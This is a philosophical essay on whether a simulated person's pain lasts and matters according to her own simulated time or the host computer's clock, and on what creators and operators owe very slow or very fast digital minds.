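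Real programs change speed for more ordinary reasons. The 86-billion-neuron simulation described earlier ran more slowly when its neurons fired more often. If a toothache raised the firing rate from about 7 times a second to 30, measuring the pain by outside clocks would make each simulated second count 1.8 times as much, only because the processors had more work to do.

### When the pain happens

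We would not need to choose between the two measures if the pain lasted only one second of host time, somewhere within the thousand years. Salom's third theorem rules this out. According to Salom, if a brain processes painful signals for five minutes, the person feels pain during those same five minutes, and smashing the brain with a hammer afterwards does not change what they felt.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a thesis in bioethics, gives another reason to think that experience keeps pace with the brain. In its example, a warlock's spell slows down everything in someone's body while you are talking to them. If their experience kept its old pace, it would run ahead of their brain, and they would experience talking to you before they did it. Similarly, if the woman's toothache were over in one host second, it would end when the host had computed almost none of the nerve signals that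 cause it.

Theorem 3 implies that the simulated woman's pain lasts a thousand years, and Lemma 2 implies that she can't notice this. The claims are consistent, because one is about when the pain occurs and the other is about what she can detect, but they are awkward together. Someone who visited the host in its four hundredth year of computing the toothache could truthfully say that she had been in pain for four centuries and still was, yet she would tell her simulated dentist that the pain lasted only a moment. Lemma 2 gives Salom a reason to ignore the host's speed when asking whether a simulated being feels pain, but not when asking how much pain it feels.

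Theorem 3 also implies that what someone feels during a period doesn't depend on what happens later. Pruss (2025), in *Consciousness and the open future*, describes a difficulty for this claim. Human beings plausibly can't feel a pain shorter than some minimum, say a tenth of a second. Halfway through the shortest possible pain, you have been in pain for only a twentieth of a second, so whether you are in pain at that moment depends on what happens next. If a laser destroyed your head just afterwards, you would not have been in pain at all.

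On the slow host, a tenth of a simulated second takes a hundred years, so whether someone is in pain in year 50 depends on whether the host is still running in year 100. Salom could set the minimum duration at a tenth of a second of host time, but the host simulates only about three trillionths of a second in that time, far too little for a neuron to fire. It seems better to attribute the pain to the whole century and stop asking whether the person is in pain at a particular instant. Experience then corresponds to the physical process over long periods, but not from moment to moment.

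### Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle

In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) discuss an "upload", a program that copies the workings of a particular person's brain. If the upload runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the world through a camera, events outside seem to happen a thousand times slower. One second outside corresponds to about 17 minutes for the upload, which can finish the morning newspaper and send a few emails while a dropped coffee mug falls.

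Bostrom and Yudkowsky distinguish this from misjudging the time. People sometimes believe it is one o'clock when it is a quarter past two, and a stimulant such as cocaine can make their thoughts race so that more time seems to have passed. But the brain's basic operations probably still run at about their usual speed. The drug makes the brain jump more quickly from one thought to the next, so it spends less subjective time on each. In the upload, by contrast, all the processing is faster.

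Subjective duration in this sense seems to follow the speed of the underlying processing, not the person's impression of it. In a closed simulation, it is therefore the same as simulated time. The woman cannot compare herself with a falling mug outside, but her second of toothache still subjectively lasts one second, whether the host takes a second or a thousand years to compute it.

The choice between objective and subjective duration can make a large practical difference. If a court sentences a fast upload to four years in prison, four objective years could mean many millennia of subjective time, while four subjective years could be over in a couple of objective days. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say they "formulate (but do not argue for)" the Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, under which subjective duration is what counts whenever the duration of an experience matters in itself.

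### Why subjective duration seems to be what counts

Mogensen rejects the principle but explains why it is attractive. We naturally judge how well someone's life goes from their own point of view. Pain is bad because of how it feels, so it seems that its felt length should be the one that matters.

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, offers you a choice between two pains, each lasting an hour at the same constant intensity. Before one of them, someone will double the speed of all the processing in your brain, so that the hour will be just like two ordinary hours of pain. Most people would choose the pain without the speedup. A difference in clock time can't explain this preference, because both pains last an hour.

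Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) compares five minutes of pain with ten minutes of the same pain during which time seems to pass twice as fast. The post argues that the two are equally bad, because the badness of a pain depends only on what it is like to have it, and these two feel exactly the same. It suggests that people may still feel the ten-minute pain is worse because it can be described as ten one-minute pains, and more pain is worse than less. But more pain is worse only when all else is equal, and here the subjective rate of time differs.

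That explains the contrary intuition well, but the argument won't convince anyone who doubts its conclusion. Someone who measures pain by outside clocks can agree that the two pains feel alike at every stage and still say that one contains twice as much pain.

Jason Schukraft, a researcher on animal welfare, argues that if two people receive the same electric shock and it hurts one of them more, what matters is how much it hurts, not the strength of the current. He suggests treating duration in the same way, so that what matters is how long a pain feels rather than how long it lasts by the clock. In *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary of his own paper for a wider audience, Mogensen replies that the strength of the current corresponds to how long your hand touches a hot stove, and the painfulness of the shock corresponds to how long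 the burning sensation lasts. We should care about how long the sensation lasts rather than the contact, but we can time the sensation with an ordinary clock.

### Flies, birds and turtles

The question also arises, in a milder form, for animals. A light that blinks fast enough looks steady, and the lowest rate at which this happens is called the critical flicker-fusion frequency. Mogensen puts this at about 60 blinks a second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and 200 to 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. For the leatherback turtle it is only 15. Assassin flies take 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare to act on it, while human light receptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain.

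Some animals may therefore live through more subjective time in a day than we do. If subjective time increased in proportion to flicker fusion frequency, a minute of pain would feel like nearly two and a half minutes to a flycatcher and 15 seconds to a leatherback turtle. These ratios are tiny compared with those computers make possible, but they could affect how people compare suffering across species.

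In his report for Rethink Priorities, Schukraft estimated about a 70 per cent chance that species differ in subjective time in ways that matter morally. Mogensen suggests 10 to 30 per cent, because he doubts that such differences make animals' pain better or worse. He is no more doubtful than Schukraft that animals experience time at different rates.

### What a feeling of duration might be

Mogensen distinguishes felt duration from judged duration. Suppose someone is in pain for six minutes but always believes it lasted only five. The mistake doesn't make her any better off. If subjective duration matters, it must be something in the experience itself, and it is hard to say what. Some psychologists complain that people who report that time flew are often only expressing surprise after looking at a clock.

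He therefore turns to the two theories of felt duration he finds most plausible. If a theory is right, we can ask whether we would care about the thing it describes for its own sake.

On the cognitivist theory, which Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips defend, we sense how fast events are happening by comparing them with the speed of our own thoughts. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took only a few seconds. On this theory, danger made the student think faster, so everything else seemed slow. The theory doesn't require sharper senses, and an experiment on people in frightening free falls found no sign of sharper vision.

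Mogensen finds this plausible as an account of the feeling, but he sees no reason why it should make pain worse. Racing thoughts may change a pain's intensity, for example by drawing attention to it or by making the sufferer imagine the worst. But if the intensity stays the same, he says, it doesn't matter how fast your thoughts move compared with the traffic. The theory also needs a way to measure amounts of thinking. Comparing those amounts between very different minds may be like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

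This criticism is less damaging to Bostrom and Yudkowsky than it looks. In their cocaine example, they set aside racing thoughts because the underlying processing hasn't sped up. They could accept that felt duration in the cognitivist sense is unimportant and still say that the speed of a whole mind matters. They would then need to explain why, which their chapter doesn't try to do.

*The Subject in Subjective Time* tries to give an explanation by distinguishing a "container view", on which welfare is a quantity of value in the universe, from a "subject view", on which welfare is valuable only because it is valuable to someone. On the subject view, changing the speed of a mind changes how much welfare happens to a given amount of the subject. During the thousand years of toothache, the woman has only a second's worth of mental life for the pain to happen to. The thesis also considers an objection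 from Mogensen that we may simply be our feelings, in which case we can't measure the subject separately from the pain.

### Pain in frames

The second theory divides experience into frames, like a film. Some evidence suggests that human vision works this way. Wheels in films can seem to turn backwards because the camera records separate pictures, and people sometimes see a real spinning disc do the same under steady light. In one experiment, viewers watched a stream of vertical lines shift sideways. Two shifts in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. But when shifts came at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds, only the first two cancelled out, although the last two were closer together. This suggests that the brain processes what we see in separate windows of roughly 450 milliseconds.

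The philosopher Carla Merino-Rajme proposes that we experience whatever happens in one frame as taking one unit of time, so an event feels longer if it fills more frames. One might conclude that pain is made of frames and that more frames mean more pain. Mogensen objects that a mind without frames seems possible. If we counted its unbroken experience as a single frame, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

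He considers two other reasons why extra frames might make a pain worse. One is that they might capture peaks that longer frames average out. Suppose badness is the square of intensity, and a pain's intensity is 2, then 8. In two frames, the badness is 4 + 64 = 68. If a slower mind feels the average, 5, throughout, the badness is 25 + 25 = 50. But a pain that never varies is equally bad either way, so this can't be a general reason to count frames.

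The other is that we may be unconscious between frames without noticing. Suppose each frame contains 20 milliseconds of pain, followed by 80 milliseconds of nothing. An ordinary second of toothache then has ten frames and only a fifth of a second of pain. If the frames stay the same length but come more often, at most fifty fit into a second, which makes it five times worse. In general, if a frame lasts x milliseconds and a gap lasts y, packing the frames more tightly can make the pain worse by a factor of at most

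1 + y/x

A mind running a million times faster than ours could suffer a million times as much per second only if ordinary pain filled about a millionth of the time we think it does. Mogensen points out that even then, the fast mind's pain would be worse because it filled more time by the clock, and felt duration still wouldn't matter in itself.

A reader of his summary objects that frames might have no duration. Their lengths would then add up to zero, however many there were, so we would have to count the frames instead. Mogensen calls this interesting and says he needs to think about it more.

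Both theories imply that the woman's toothache feels equally long however fast the host computer runs. Her thoughts and her surroundings slow down together, so their relative speed stays the same, and her second of pain contains the same number of frames. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would be right about her if either theory described what makes long pains bad, but Mogensen argues against them that neither does.

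### Copies that run at different speeds

Many people find the principle most convincing when they think about Simone, whose recorded brain activity runs on computers of different speeds. Each copy has the same experiences, and none can tell how fast its computer is, so their pleasures and pains seem equally good or bad for them. If so, subjective time must be the right measure, since the copies differ in clock time but not in subjective time. Mogensen accepts this inference but denies that the copies' experiences must be equally good or bad.

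As described earlier, Mogensen objects that saying the copies can't tell their experiences apart requires a way of matching their moments, and that the usual choices already assume an answer. A defender might reply that two experiences are equally bad if there is any way of matching their moments so that the subject can't tell the members of each pair apart. In Mogensen's counterexample, a mind feels a constant pain for one second and then ceases to exist. It has almost no memory, so every moment feels like every other. If the same mind felt the same pain for two seconds instead, we could match each moment t of the shorter pain with the moment 2t of the longer one, and the subject couldn't tell the members of any pair apart. The defender's rule would therefore count the two pains as equally bad, but the two-second pain is surely worse.

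The example refutes the proposed rule, but it doesn't show that slowing a computer makes pain worse. Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps to simulate one second, and compare three runs.

| Run | Steps | Simulated time | Host time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 second | 1 second |
| B | 2,000 | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| C | 1,000 | 1 second | 2 seconds |

Everyone can agree that B contains more pain than A. The dispute is about C, in which the host has only slowed down. Mogensen's example doesn't specify whether the longer pain involves twice as much mental processing, as in B, or the same processing at half the speed, as in C. Anyone who agrees that the longer pain is worse may be picturing B. Mogensen could reply that his imaginary mind doesn't work in steps, but then we can learn less from it about Simone's copies, which do.

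Another argument for treating the copies alike is that they carry out the same computation. Mogensen answers, as before, that a model that leaves out time is probably incomplete. But the case for equal suffering doesn't need a computational model. Suppose two physically identical brains go through the same events, except that in one, signals travel twice as fast and neurons wait half as long between firings, so it finishes in half the time. Many people would say that both brains' owners suffered equally.

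Mogensen's paper doesn't refute this intuition. In the 2023 version, he says he gives no positive argument for measuring a pain's duration by clock time, though he thinks the idea is much more plausible than it first appears. He also gives some credence to the view that neither kind of duration matters fundamentally and something else explains why longer pains are worse.

The intuition about the two brains may not apply to everything that makes a life go well. If two people want to see their children grow up and one thinks twice as fast as the other, the faster thinker's wish doesn't seem twice as important.

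### Counting states

If neither clock measures the amount of pain, perhaps we should count the steps the program runs. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik 2011) began an online discussion of Bostrom and Yudkowsky's chapter. Pablo Stafforini suggested there that running the same program more slowly spreads the pain over a longer time without changing its quantity. Tomasik agreed, saying that if an algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, running those steps matters equally at any speed. On this view, the thousand-year toothache is as bad as an ordinary second of toothache.

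It is hard to decide what counts as a step. If the programmers simulate the woman in steps of half a millisecond instead of a millisecond, each second of her life takes twice as many steps, but her tooth presumably doesn't hurt twice as much. The steps counted must be events that matter to her experience, such as the firing of her simulated neurons, rather than whatever operations the program uses.

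Counting can even support the opposite answer. In a comment on Mogensen's summary, a reader called Vasco proposes that time comes in tiny units and that an experience is a series of states, one for each unit. Suppose a mind is conscious in state 1 and unconscious in state 0, and each conscious state has a welfare of 1.

| Version | States | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
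| Half speed | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Double speed | 1, 1 | 2 |

Halving the mind's speed doubles its total welfare, because each state occupies two units of time. Speeding it up merges neighbouring states and adds their welfare together, so the total doesn't change. By this rule, a second of toothache stretched over a thousand years is 32 billion times as bad as an ordinary one. But Vasco allows that most of the tiny states may be nearly empty of experience, in which case slowing a mind down might only add more of these and hardly change the total.

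### Slower signals or longer gaps

Another reader of Mogensen's summary points out that at a lower clock speed, a processor's signals cross the chip as fast as before, and the processor then waits longer for the next tick. The reader thinks this wait matters no more morally than a period of unconsciousness.

In the earlier example of a computer that spends almost all its time waiting, the circuits are active for a total of a hundredth of a second per simulated second. If the host spreads that second's 10,000 ticks over a thousand years, it ticks about once every five weeks. Even someone who measures pain by outside clocks could then say that the woman suffers for only a hundredth of a second, just as she would if the same chip ran the simulation in real time.

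If someone instead built a physical copy of her brain in which every signal moved 32 billion times more slowly, signals would be travelling at almost every moment of the thousand years. By outside clocks, the copy would suffer for a thousand years, about three trillion times as long as the woman on the chip, although both would go through the same mental events and say the same things about them.

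This conclusion assumes that the woman feels no pain during the waits. Mogensen mentions that consciousness might work like a flat screen, which holds each picture until the next one replaces it. If so, her pain might continue through each five-week wait, and the chip would contain a thousand years of pain too. As with longer pauses, functionalists have reason to deny this, because a waiting computer isn't changing state. People who measure pain by the clock need to know which account is right before they can say how long the toothache lasts.

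### The three pains compared

Lee doubts that a pain has an intrinsic amount. On his "atomic" view, the stream of consciousness is a series of short experiences, each presenting a brief stretch of events all at once. How long a pain felt is how long it seems when the person looks back on it, not a feature of the pain itself.

Lee notices the same kind of matching that Mogensen uses. If we pair each moment t of a five-minute pain with the moment 3t of a fifteen-minute pain of the same intensity, the paired moments feel the same to the person. Mogensen thinks the longer pain is obviously worse and concludes that we can't infer anything about how bad a pain is from such matching. Lee accepts that the two pains may not differ intrinsically as experiences.

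He admits that this conflicts with common sense. If someone promised to make you remember an hour of agony as brief, you would hardly dread it less. He also says that hedonism, which values lives by adding up their pleasure and pain, would be ill-defined if nobody could say how much of either a life contained. That is a serious drawback for a theory of how experience is organised in time.

The table shows how long the toothache lasts by each measure, in ordinary seconds or years, for each of the three cases. In the fourth row, x is the length of a burst of pain and y is the length of the gap after it when the mind runs in real time.

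| What measures the pain | Slowdown factor 1: one simulated second in one host second | Slowdown factor 3.2 × 10^10: one simulated second in 1,000 host years | Slowdown factor 3.2 × 10^-11: 1,000 simulated years in one host second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective duration | 1 second | 1 second | 1,000 years |
| Number of relevant mental events | 1 second | 1 second | 1,000 years |
| Host time | 1 second | 1,000 years | 1 second |
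| Host time filled by bursts of fixed length | 1 second | 1 second | At most 1 + y/x seconds |
| Number of tiny physical states | 1 second | 1,000 years, or about 1 second if the added states are empty | 1,000 years' worth, felt as greater intensity |
| Nothing intrinsic to the pain | No definite amount | No definite amount | No definite amount |

For a closed simulation, the woman's own clock seems the better measure of how long her pain lasts. Otherwise, slowing the host for one second could turn a happy life into a terrible one without changing anything she thinks or says about it, and two brains going through the same events could differ greatly in how much they suffer. Counting simulated time also avoids the problem of how finely the program divides its steps. But these are intuitions about what would be strange, and Mogensen is right that nobody has explained why the pace of a mind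 should determine how much pain it contains.

Even a small doubt makes a large difference at these speeds. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that the simulated person's clock is the right measure and 10 per cent confident that host time is. Weighted by those probabilities, the slow second of toothache is as bad as about a hundred years of ordinary toothache, and the fast thousand years as bad as about nine hundred.

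## What is owed to beings who live very slowly or very fast

After settling how long the simulated woman's toothache lasts, we still have to decide what to do about it. Speed might affect whether she has moral status, how much her welfare counts over a given period, or how urgently outsiders should act. These are separate questions. For example, a patient with a broken wrist has the same moral status as a patient with a heart attack, but doctors treat the heart attack first.

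### Whether a slow being matters

Bostrom and Yudkowsky adopt Frances Kamm's definition, on which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that there are things we may not do to it for its own sake. They suggest that the capacity to feel pain gives a being some moral status, and that a being who also has the self-awareness and reasoning of a human adult has as much moral status as a human adult. In *Reality+*, Chalmers thinks consciousness is enough for moral status, even without pleasure or pain. He imagines "Vulcans" who perceive, think and pursue goals but never feel good or bad, and says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work.

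On either view, slowing the host can't take away the woman's moral status unless it takes away her consciousness or her ability to reason. In her simulated kitchen she reasons as well as anyone, and she can follow an argument even if she takes ten thousand years to answer it. If a theory implies that no one simulated on a slow host has experiences, she loses her status because she lacks experiences.

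Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. This principle arguably covers the slow woman, though a critic could reply that she lacks our functionality because she can't catch a cup in a real kitchen. We couldn't catch one either if someone moved us to a world where events happened a billion times faster, and the move would hardly make it acceptable to hurt us.

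Chalmers considers the suggestion that simulations count for less if they are brief. He finds it somewhat implausible, and asks how it would look if we were the ones in the simulation. We can ask the same about speed. If physicists discovered that our universe runs on a computer that takes a thousand years to simulate each second, few people would conclude that torture had never mattered much. But the discovery would also prove that slow computers can support consciousness, so the example only shows that speed seems irrelevant to moral status once we grant consciousness.

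In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik proposed that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. This criterion would make speed irrelevant, and he applied it even to a machine that performs one operation every million years. In 2016 he called it slightly inadequate, partly because it assumes we already know which systems contain a "you", which is in dispute for a very slow machine.

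### Beings we can never talk to

Some philosophers think moral status depends partly on relationships. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, cite Mary Ann Warren, who holds that pets and human babies have a higher status because of their relationships with us than their own capacities would give them. Warren also thinks certain psychological capacities are enough for moral status. On this account, slowness might deprive the woman of the extra status that relationships would have given her, but not of the status she has because of her own mind.

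Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, discuss a related principle, that we may give more consideration to those who take part in our social lives. They point out that it could favour a digital assistant over a human stranger on the other side of the world. The slow woman would count as a stranger too, because if she took ten seconds of her own time to answer a question, we would wait 10,000 years for her reply. But partiality towards friends is mainly a reason to help them first, and doesn't permit hurting strangers.

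The slow woman fares worse under views based on bargaining. If a being's claims depend on what it can offer or threaten, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than we do may have strong claims, while she has almost none. Shulman and Bostrom object that this approach comes "perilously close" to the view that might makes right, and that it can't guide people who want to help the vulnerable.

Parents have special duties to a newborn even though the newborn can't speak to them, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggest that creators or owners of artificial minds may have similar duties. If so, whoever starts the slow machine owes the woman more than a passer-by does. But the creator will die before the woman has lived a tenth of a second, so the duty will do her little good unless someone else takes it over.

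### Which pain to treat first

Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether it is more urgent to relieve a fast artificial mind's pain than a human's. Suppose the pains are equally intense and continue until someone treats them. If subjective duration is the right measure, delaying treatment by D seconds of host time adds D/σ subjective seconds of pain, where σ is the slowdown factor.

| Being | Life lived in one host year | Pain added by one day's delay |
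|---|---|---|
| The slow woman | 0.001 seconds | About 3 millionths of a second |
| An ordinary person | 1 year | 1 day |
| A mind running 1,000 times faster | 1,000 years | 2.7 years |
| A mind living 1,000 years per second | 32 billion years | 86 million years |

A doctor who can treat only one patient at a time should therefore start with the fastest. But if each pain would end by itself after what feels to the sufferer like an hour, the second-fastest mind's pain is over in 3.6 seconds and the fastest mind's in about a tenth of a microsecond. The doctor can't reach either in time and should go to the ordinary person. Delay is worse for a faster mind, but there is also less time to help it.

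Safeguards for a very fast mind have to be set up in advance. A program could check the simulation at every step and pause it at the first sign of severe pain, giving the engineers as long as they needed to respond. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, consider similar monitoring for Emma, an imaginary brain emulation whom a company tests and alters until her goals suit its purposes. At one stage she lives through about ten million subjective years in just under two host years. Monitoring might miss her suffering because, for much of her training, her brain is in states unlike any normal human's. The company also has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than suffering itself.

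The slow woman's rescuers have a thousand years to prevent her next second of pain, but they shouldn't leave it to their descendants. If they have a one per cent chance each year of losing the knowledge or equipment to help, there is only a 37 per cent chance that they could still help her after a century. They might also be wrong to measure her pain in her own time rather than host time. Even a 10 per cent chance that host time is the right measure makes her case a tenth as urgent as an ordinary patient's, instead of 32 billion times less urgent.

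To help her, an engineer would have to open the closed simulation and change its state between two steps. Doctors normally ask for consent first, but five seconds of conversation would take 5,000 years. The engineer would have to treat her like an unconscious patient and do what she would almost certainly accept.

### A four-year prison sentence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of a convicted upload raises a similar problem, because courts imprison people for several reasons. An upload running at a thousand times human speed would experience four years in prison in about 35 hours of ordinary time.

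Punishment and reform depend on what the prisoner experiences, so the court should use subjective time for those purposes, but protecting the public depends on how long the prisoner is away in outside time. A fast upload could serve four subjective years and be free before its victim had left hospital. The court could then pause the upload until four outside years had passed, which would protect the public without adding to the time the prisoner experiences. The prisoner might still lose friends and work outside during the pause, so the pause would need its own justification.

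For the slow woman, four outside years would last four thousandths of a second, while four simulated years would take 126 billion outside years, about nine times the age of the universe. A court in her own simulation would not have this problem, because the judge, the prisoner and the public would all run at the same speed.

### Slowing, pausing and switching off

In *Re*, a message to an online mailing list, Corbin (2001) argued that people may run conscious simulated beings at any speed, or shut them down, but must never be cruel to them. Robert Bradbury had worried that older beings would get a shrinking share of the computer as their creators made new beings. Corbin replied that existing in a simulation is better than not existing, and that creators may do what they like with their own computers.

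In a closed simulation, the woman wouldn't notice her shrinking share, but it could still harm her. If the host will last another T years, she has T/σ simulated years left, so halving the simulation's speed halves the rest of her life. If money is the limit, slowing her also shortens her life, because each simulated second then costs more in storage. Slowing is harmless to her only if the host will last as long as she needs it, she has no ties to anyone outside, and her welfare is measured in simulated time.

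Bradbury mentioned beings who get one clock tick every trillion years. If each tick simulates a tenth of a millisecond, one second of life takes 10^16 years. No one can expect a machine to last that long, so slowing someone to that rate in practice kills them. Bradbury was concerned that a rule against ever erasing such beings would limit what their creators could become. The concern is reasonable, since a slow mind occupies as much memory as a fast one, but slowing a being this much is no more acceptable than erasing it.

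Pausing a simulated person harms her only through what happens afterwards, so the amount of harm depends on whether the simulation resumes. Suppose two engineers each pause a simulated person, one to move the computer to a safer building and the other to wipe its memory. During the pause, the two people are in the same condition. If the safer building burns down with the only copy inside, both people have lost the rest of their lives. The engineer who moved the computer may still not be to blame, because blame depends on the risk an engineer knowingly took.

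Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers store the complete state of the most advanced artificial minds when they end a run, so that someone could revive them later. They suggest that spending about 0.1 per cent of the running budget on this may be reasonable. If storing every final state is too expensive, developers could keep enough information to reconstruct it exactly. For the woman, her starting state and the program would be enough. But reconstructing her final state that way means running her whole life again, and Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of a program contain twice as much experience as one, so she could have to go through the toothache a second time.

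Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem. Nobody has a clear rule for when to make one, every revived copy is another person to look after, and someone may eventually destroy the backups too.

If death is bad because of the life it takes away, the harm of switching the woman off depends on how much more life she would have had. On a machine that stays on Earth and takes a thousand years to simulate each second of her life, she would have at most about 58 more days of experience. If her owners could move her to a faster machine, she might have decades.

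How much life someone has left affects whom we should save more clearly than whom we may kill. Chalmers says it would be wrong to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. If all five were on the slow host, they would have less than ten months of life left between them, and someone who only added up the years would choose the human. But we don't think it is acceptable to kill five very old people to save a child. As Bostrom and Shulman say, two people can have equal moral status even if the younger one should get a life-saving treatment because they would benefit more.

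### Who controls the machine

Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that emulated people would be extremely vulnerable. He starts from a definition on which you are vulnerable to someone if you lack something you need to flourish, can get it only from them, and they are free to withhold it. You are less vulnerable if more people could provide what you need, if you need it less, or if the providers have less freedom to withhold it. An emulated person may depend on the computer's owner for life without ever having agreed to it, whereas an adult who boards a plane accepts dependence on the pilot for a few hours.

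Chomanski uses a story to test whether it is permissible to create someone who will be in another person's power. A genie offers a man called Balthasar to let a frozen embryo grow into a person with a good chance of a decent life. If Balthasar accepts, he will hold a device that can change the person's character or kill them. Chomanski thinks Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone always acts justly, but must refuse in a world where people enjoy cruelty. In our world, the answer depends on whether institutions can stop people from abusing their power.

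A slow host makes this much harder, because about forty generations of operators would control it during one simulated second. If each generation has a 99 per cent chance of treating the woman decently, the chance that all forty do is about two-thirds. A cruel generation that left the speed alone could hurt her for only a fortieth of a second of her time, but it could also delete her or speed up the host. If the host is very fast instead, an operator who takes one second to correct a mistake may leave someone in misery for a thousand simulated years.

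Chomanski distrusts central regulators because he thinks they would be as imperfect as the creators they supervised. He suggests that emulated people could earn money, pay competing agencies to protect them, and switch if the service was bad. This might work for a fast mind if it could stop its own simulation in an emergency, but the slow woman would take 60,000 years to spend a minute choosing an agency. His proposal for emulated animals, which can't sign contracts, suits her better. Other people could sue on her behalf and keep part of any damages, which would reward them for checking on her.

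### Starting a life the machine can't finish

People sometimes have a child who they know will probably die young, and many would say this can be permissible if the child's life is good while it lasts. Similarly, a simulated life can be worth starting even if the host will fail before that life's natural end. Parents who wait a few years will conceive a different child, so the child they have now can't complain that they should have waited. Programmers, however, can keep the woman's starting state and run it later on a faster machine. If the starting state determines who she is, they could have given her a full life, and she can reasonably complain that they didn't.

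Her complaint is stronger if she begins as a copy of an adult with plans for the next forty years. Shulman and Bostrom say that dying young when one could have lived long may be a great deprivation, and that this could give digital minds a strong claim to resources. They also point out that running someone faster benefits a person who already exists. So even people who see no duty to create happy lives can accept a reason to speed up a life that has already begun.

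Creators should also consider which part of the life the host can complete. If the programmers start from a scan of a woman with toothache, and the host fails after 3,000 years, she will have had three seconds of life, all of them painful. The happy decades that the program never reaches won't benefit her, so a decent creator would at least start at a better moment.

Corbin's reply that existing is better than not existing is a poor defence of creating beings carelessly. Bradley and Saad quote Schwitzgebel's comparison with someone who supports a colleague's pay rise and then steals $1,000 from her. The colleague may be better off overall, but the theft still wrongs her. They add that a company can't make up for hurting one copy of Emma by being generous to another. Creators also can't rely on a being's approval, since they may have designed it to approve. Bostrom and Shulman say we should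 try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist.

### When nobody knows whether she is conscious

Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if our evidence gives it a non-negligible chance of having interests that matter in their own right. Anyone who takes computational functionalism seriously should accept that a slow simulation easily meets this standard. How much to do for the woman then depends on the resources required. Choosing a painless starting point takes almost none, and storing her final state may take few compared with running her, so both are worth doing even if she is probably not conscious. Not starting the simulation at all often takes even fewer resources.

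Making large sacrifices for people on slow hosts requires more confidence that they are conscious. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they are, five of them count in expectation for half an ordinary person. Chalmers's verdict about killing five of them to save one ordinary person then no longer follows from adding up lives. He reaches it because he is confident that full simulations of humans are conscious. In a 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, *David Chalmers on Reality Virtual Worlds and the Problems of Philosophy*, he allows that intelligence or planning might give a being some lesser status without consciousness; if so, the woman would have that status at any speed.

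Uncertainty is also a reason not to slow down someone who already lives at normal speed, because the effect on her could depend greatly on which view is true.

| If this view is true | Slowing a contented person | Slowing a person in pain |
|---|---|---|
| Slow hosts are conscious, and her clock measures welfare | No change, if the host lasts long enough | No change, if the host lasts long enough |
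| Slow hosts are conscious, and host time measures welfare | Her contentment counts for more | Her pain counts for more |
| Slow hosts aren't conscious | Her experience ends until someone speeds her up again | Her pain ends, along with the rest of her experience |

An owner who slows a contented person to save money therefore risks ending her conscious life. Slowing a person in pain might work as an anaesthetic, but it might also make a second of toothache as bad as a thousand years of it. Pausing her while someone repairs the tooth is much safer, because she probably feels nothing during a pause.
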